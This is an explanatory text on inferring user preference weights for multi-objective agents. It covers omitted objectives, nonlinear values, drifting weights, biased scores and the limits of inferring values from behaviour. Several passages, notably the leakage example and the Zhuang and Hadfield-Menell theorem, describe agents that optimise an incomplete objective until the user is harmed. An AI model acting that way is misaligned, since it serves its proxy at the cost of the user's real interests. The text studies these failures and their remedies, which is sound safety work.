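The agent fits the trials perfectly with a weight of 0.8 on speed. On the new service, leakage equals speed, so each unit of speed is worth 1 − 2 = −1 to the user. The agent still values it at 0.8 and therefore picks the fastest option, which is the worst one for the user.

When the user cares about an objective that isn't listed, the fitted weight on a single listed objective equals its true weight plus the missing objective's weight times how much the missing objective changes per unit of the listed one. For example, if the true weight is 1, the missing objective's weight is −2, and the missing objective rises by 0.1 per unit of the listed one, the fitted weight is 1 + (−2 × 0.1) = 0.8. With several listed objectives, the error falls on those that rise and fall with the missing one.

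The trials contain no sign of the problem because leakage never varies separately from speed. If it did, two runs with the same speed would get different scores. At a speed of 30, leakage of 1.5 gives a score of 27 and leakage of 4.5 gives 21. An agent might mistake this difference for noise, but it can check by asking the user to score the same recording twice. Those two scores would differ if noise were the cause, but not if an objective were missing.

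The best remedy is to find out what is missing and measure it. Once the agent records leakage, the first trial and the run on the new service are enough to infer the correct weights of 1 and −2. But someone has to think of leakage first, perhaps because the user explains a low score. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that a perfect reward specification is routinely impossible, so researchers should design agents assuming some gap will remain. It compares the problem to a contract that leaves gaps on purpose for a better-informed third party to fill later.

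### Optimising an incomplete list

A small omission can do great harm if the agent optimises hard enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove this for a user who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. They define every attribute as something the user wants more of, so leakage would enter their model as privacy. The theorem assumes that:

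- the user's utility rises continuously with every attribute, and the agent's objective rises continuously with every attribute it includes;
- the attributes compete for limited resources;
- the agent keeps going until its own objective is as high as it can be;
- for any level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the user;
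- an omitted attribute can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

Under these conditions, the user's utility eventually falls without limit, whichever attributes the designers included. The fourth condition is also necessary for a result this general.

The theorem's condition excludes some users with fixed weights. Suppose speed and privacy can add up to at most 10, and the user gives speed a weight of 1 and privacy a weight of 2. An agent that maximises speed alone lowers the user's utility by one point for each unit of privacy it trades for speed. But an agent that maximises privacy alone keeps making the user better off, so the harm here depends on which objective the designers left out. The condition holds when, for example, each attribute brings less benefit per unit of resources as it grows and some technical requirements are met.

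Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each at 5. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, those two reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1. As the system optimises any two of the attributes, the total rises at first and then falls below its starting level.

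They offer two remedies. The first is for the agent to keep every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain for the user. This is hard to do for attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for the user to revise the objective at regular intervals or switch the agent off. This guarantees improvement if the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the user to respond, and always works on the attributes that currently matter most. If the agent may waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

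Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about a person's values an objective must contain to be safe. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises an objective that depends only on outcomes. If the result is to stay above a chosen safety threshold, the information must be at least

(1 / attainability) × D

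Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to achieve. D measures how far the threshold is above the result of optimising an unrelated objective. If the threshold is 0.5, optimising the unrelated objective gives 0.01, and attainability is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the requirement is about 2.3 million bits. Six weights that sum to one take only about 50 bits to specify to three decimal places.

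This bound assumes that one cannot infer the value of an outcome from the value of another or, in a second version, from the value of an outcome in a different group. If someone's values were a weighted sum of six measured objectives, six weights would determine the value of every outcome and the bound would not apply. The bound is therefore relevant to whatever the list of objectives leaves out. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with very little information can still improve on uninformed behaviour if it optimises gently, for example by staying close to a standard policy. An agent with inferred weights could do something similar by preferring policies that resemble those its user has already scored.

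### Values that are not a weighted sum

Even when the list of objectives is complete, a user may not trade them off at a fixed rate. Suppose the delivery service's Balanced policy returns (4, 4) instead of (6, 6), while Fast still returns (10, 0) and Cheap (0, 10). For any weights that sum to one, Balanced scores 4 and either Fast or Cheap scores at least 5, so Balanced is never the best policy under linear weights. But a user who judges each delivery by its weaker objective would choose Balanced, scoring it 4 and the other two 0.

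Regression on those three scores gives each objective a weight of 0.12. The agent then predicts 1.2 for both Fast and Cheap and 1.0 for Balanced, so it ranks the user's favourite last. If the agent also fits a constant, it matches all three scores exactly, with a weight of −2 on each objective and a constant of 20. This match is weak evidence for the formula, because the regression has as many unknowns as scores. The formula would also give a score of 20 to a delivery that achieved nothing.

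Nonlinear values cause a pattern in the errors that random noise would not keep producing. Here the balanced run scores 3.0 more than the first formula predicts, and both lopsided runs score 1.2 less.

One reply is that the agent can randomise, as on the booking line. A coin toss between Fast and Cheap averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Lu and colleagues that linear weights can reach any point on the Pareto frontier when policies can be random. In this example, however, the weights don't determine the mixture, because equal weights give every mixture the same score and any other weights favour Fast or Cheap alone.

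The reply also works only for a user who cares about averages. Each delivery is still either (10, 0) or (0, 10), and a user who judges deliveries one at a time scores them all at 0. A business that sends hundreds of parcels may be happy with the average, but someone sending one parcel will never experience it. The agent therefore needs to know whether the user is judging a single run or the average over many.

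The 2019 experiments could not reveal this problem. Yang and colleagues made sure the Deep Sea Treasure frontier was convex, and every fruit in their Fruit Tree is the best choice under some linear weights. Neither task contains anything like the new Balanced policy, so good results on them don't show how well the method would serve someone who prefers such a policy.

The remedy is to fit a nonlinear formula, for example by adding the lower of the two returns as a third term. Even with a perfect estimate of the user's values, though, the agent may not have a policy that suits them, because training on linear weights doesn't reward it for learning Balanced. Yang and colleagues mention earlier methods that maximise the worst objective, or the number of objectives above a threshold, but those methods require knowing the user's preferences in advance.

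When the score is nonlinear, step-by-step scores also don't add up to the score of the whole run, so they can't replace it, although they worked well for OpTI-BFM. If one delivery returns (10, 0) and the next (0, 10), a user who judges the whole day by its weaker objective gives it 10, but the separate scores add up to 0. The agent has to keep track of what it has achieved so far, because that determines what the user needs next.

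### Weights that change

A caller who is normally patient may be in a hurry today. Suppose their brevity weight was 0.3 for 15 calls and is now 0.6. If all the calls are equally informative and the scores are exact, an agent that treats all of them alike estimates an average of the old and new weights. It needs 16 more calls before its estimate is high enough to switch from Thorough to Short.

The agent can adapt faster by giving older scores less influence. If each score counts for 80 per cent as much as the one after it, the agent switches after four calls. However, its estimate never becomes more precise than one based on nine equally weighted scores, no matter how many it collects.

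Rupf and colleagues tested this kind of discounting with OpTI-BFM. In a single episode of 30,000 steps, a simulated walker had to match a target speed that began to rise or fall after an initial period. Without discounting, the agent settled on the first target and then struggled to follow the changes. Some discounting improved its tracking, but with too much, its uncertainty didn't shrink fast enough and it could settle on poor behaviour.

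Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, prove a bound that shows the same trade-off. If the agent infers the weights from its last L steps, its expected error is at most

A/√L + (L + 1)ρ/√2

The first term is the error from having too little data, where A reflects how noisy the data are. The second is the error from old data, where ρ is the fraction by which the weights move towards a new random target at each step. With A = 1 and ρ = 0.001, the bound is 0.24 for 20 steps, 0.17 for 79 steps and 0.74 for 1,000 steps. Beyond about 79 steps, a longer history increases the bound. If the weights drift eight times as fast, the best history is a quarter as long and the smallest bound is twice as large. The proof assumes that the history would reveal the weights if they stayed fixed.

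The BECON agent also receives stated weights that may be outdated or inaccurate. It blends these with its own estimate and relies more on the stated weights when its estimate is uncertain. It had the highest average score in all eight simulated tasks with drifting weights and safety limits, though its lead ranged from 7.08 against 7.03 in a building's energy system to 4.45 against 3.37 for a humanoid robot. BECON's history contains states, actions, vector rewards and stated weights, but no scores from a user.

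### Dynamic Preference Inference

Cao and colleagues call their approach to changing priorities Dynamic Preference Inference, or DPI. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. A network reads the last three observations and produces a probability distribution over the weights.
2. The agent draws eight sets of weights from the distribution.
3. It predicts the vector return for each set and keeps the set with the highest weighted total.
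4. It acts with its preference-conditioned policy for those weights.

The researchers tested DPI in two main environments, each with five objectives. In Queue, the agent decides whether to wait or push in before its energy runs out. In Maze, it must reach a goal while the deadline shrinks by 30 per cent, new hazards appear or movement starts to use twice as much energy. The table gives the average return and the percentage of episodes in which the agent got its food or reached the goal. Each result for DPI comes from ten training runs with 200 test episodes each.

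| Agent | Queue return | Queue success | Maze return | Maze success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | −4.2 | 10% | 16.2 | 1% |
| Envelope method, weights set by rules | −3.5 | 25% | 10.4 | about 0% |
| DPI | 10.3 | 40% | 30.2 | 59% |
| Trained only on return | 15.0 | 1% | 85.6 | about 0% |
| Trained only on success | −5.6 | 47% | −15.3 | 61% |
| Told about events | 14.4 | 49% | 40.3 | 63% |

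DPI did far better than the agents in the first two rows. The agents in the next two rows each beat DPI on the measure they trained for but did badly on the other, whereas DPI did reasonably well on both. In a modified version of the HalfCheetah robot task, DPI succeeded in 81 per cent of episodes, compared with 53 per cent for the envelope method and nearly 100 per cent for an agent that received information about events.

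DPI doesn't infer what a user wants, because training favours weights that give the agent's own returns a high weighted total. If the agent has recently earned 8 for speed and 2 for safety, this pushes the weights towards speed, even for a user who cares mostly about safety. Cao and colleagues add a term that keeps the weights aligned with the returns, partly to stop the agent from prioritising goals it can't currently reach. That may be sensible for an agent that sets its own priorities, but an agent that serves a user also needs evidence from that user.

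When the weights change with something the agent can observe, the agent doesn't have to forget older data. A caller may be hurried every weekday morning and patient every evening, so the agent can estimate separate weights for each. Hudson and colleagues also use features of the situation to predict people's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that one person may need different replies when exploring a topic and when making a critical decision. It identifies separating stable preferences from passing noise as the key challenge.

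To check for a change over time, the agent can ask the user to score an old recording again. If a long call now gets a lower score, the user has either become less patient or started to use the scale differently. Rescoring a recording with a different mix of objectives, such as a short call, helps to distinguish the two. If the user now cares more about brevity, the long call should lose more points than the short one, but if they simply mark everything two points lower, both will lose the same.

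### Scores that mislead

Ordinary noise averages out over enough runs, but a drifting scale may not. Suppose a caller has a brevity weight of 0.3 and becomes stricter during the session, taking off another half point each time, while the agent happens to make each successful call one turn longer than the last.

| Call | Turns | Accurate score | Score given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
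| 2 | 5 | 12.5 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 12.2 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 7 | 11.9 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 8 | 11.6 | 9.6 |

Weights of 0.8 on brevity and 0.8 on success fit the scores exactly. If the agent assumes these weights reflect the caller's scoring scale and divides them by their total, it gets a brevity weight of 0.5 and switches from Thorough to Short. It could catch the mistake by replaying the first call at the end, because the caller would now score it 10.3 instead of 12.8. Playing the calls in random order also helps, because the caller's growing strictness then no longer looks like a dislike of long calls.

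Systematic errors are harder to catch because they don't change over time, so repeating a call doesn't reveal them. A caller who is irritated by every extra turn may take off 0.7 points per turn, although on reflection they would take off only 0.3. If they score success accurately, the inferred weights are again equal and the agent again chooses Short. By their considered values, they lose 1.7 points per call.

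People also can't score what they don't notice. If the user in the first example never learns about the leaks, they score every run by its speed alone. The agent then finds a weight of 1 on speed in every environment and never sees a conflicting score, although the user would be horrified by the leaks. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) lists partial observability, irrationality, and differences between people among the problems that undermine the standard model of how people choose. It treats them as hidden context, meaning information that affects the feedback but is unavailable to the learning system.

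The best remedy for systematic error is a second kind of evidence that is unlikely to share it. The agent could ask the caller for another rating a day later, when the irritation has passed, or offer a choice between an extra turn and a higher chance of a booking. For leaks, it would have to tell the user what happened before asking for a score. If the two kinds of evidence disagree, at least one is misleading, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

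### Can behaviour separate values from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour can settle this question by itself. They describe a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into actions. Different pairs can produce the same behaviour. For example, the same actions could come from a person who pursues a reward perfectly, one who pursues its exact opposite and gets everything wrong, or one who has no preferences and acts out of habit.

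This ambiguity is harder to resolve than the one between users with weights of 0.42 and 0.58 in the original delivery service, where Balanced returned (6, 6). A choice between Fast and Cheap separates those two users because the agent assumes that both choose well. Without that assumption, a user who always picks Balanced might have a speed weight of 0.5, or a weight of 0.7 and a habit of taking the middle option. Other menus could reveal that habit, but a more complicated one could explain the new choices too.

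Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, because some absurd pairs of reward and planner, such as one in which the person acts purely out of habit, are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the correct explanation also gives an explanation that is about as simple. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and that these can't come from the behaviour itself.

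One reply is to accept the result and supply the needed assumptions. The usual exp(score) model assumes that people are more likely to choose better options. Using a list of objectives with non-negative weights also helps, because it rules out the explanation that a user wants slow, expensive deliveries and keeps failing to get them. In practice, the assumptions must be close enough to the truth, and even a reasonable one can mislead, as it does for the user who habitually takes the middle option.

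Another reply is to learn people's errors from tasks where their goals are known. If a study pays people a fixed amount per point, and they still take the middle option when another pays more, the agent can allow for that habit elsewhere. This assumes that they really want the money and make the same errors in both settings. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) reports mixed results from trying to learn such errors from simulated demonstrators. Learning the errors could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but it required an approximate model of planning, and the approximation hurt performance more than learning the errors improved it.

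Direct scores avoid part of the problem. The agent doesn't have to work out how a person's values led to their actions, because the score is supposed to report the value itself. If the report is accurate, the weights follow from a few equations. But giving a score is also behaviour, and for any set of weights there is a pattern of errors that would explain the scores:

error = score − w · return

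A score of 5.8 for Fast may come from an accurate user with a speed weight of 0.58, or from a user with a weight of 0.5 who overrates fast deliveries by 0.8. Regression yields the first explanation because it assumes that rating errors average zero for every run. The scores alone can't confirm that people rate this way.

### Which failures more data can fix

Whether more data helps depends on what kind the agent collects. The table compares more runs like those the agent already has with the evidence it would need.

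| Problem | Effect of more runs of the same kind | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing objective | A more precise estimate of the wrong weight | Runs where the missing objective varies separately, and a way to measure it |
| Nonlinear values | The best linear approximation for those runs | A wider mix of returns and a formula that can bend |
| Changing weights | Better tracking if the runs are recent, worse if old ones count equally | Recent scores, or observable signs of a change |
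| Random noise | A more accurate estimate | More scores |
| Drifting scale | The same error if the order of runs stays the same | Repeated recordings and a random order |
| Systematic error | More confidence in the wrong weights | Other feedback, and justified assumptions about the user's errors |

Collecting more of the same data reliably helps only with random noise. For the other problems, an agent that has already scored 15 similar calls would usually learn more from one unusual call, a repeated recording or a question about why the caller gave a low score than from another similar call. Systematic error is the hardest problem because the agent's data may contain no conflict, and the agent has to rely on knowledge about people that the scores don't contain.
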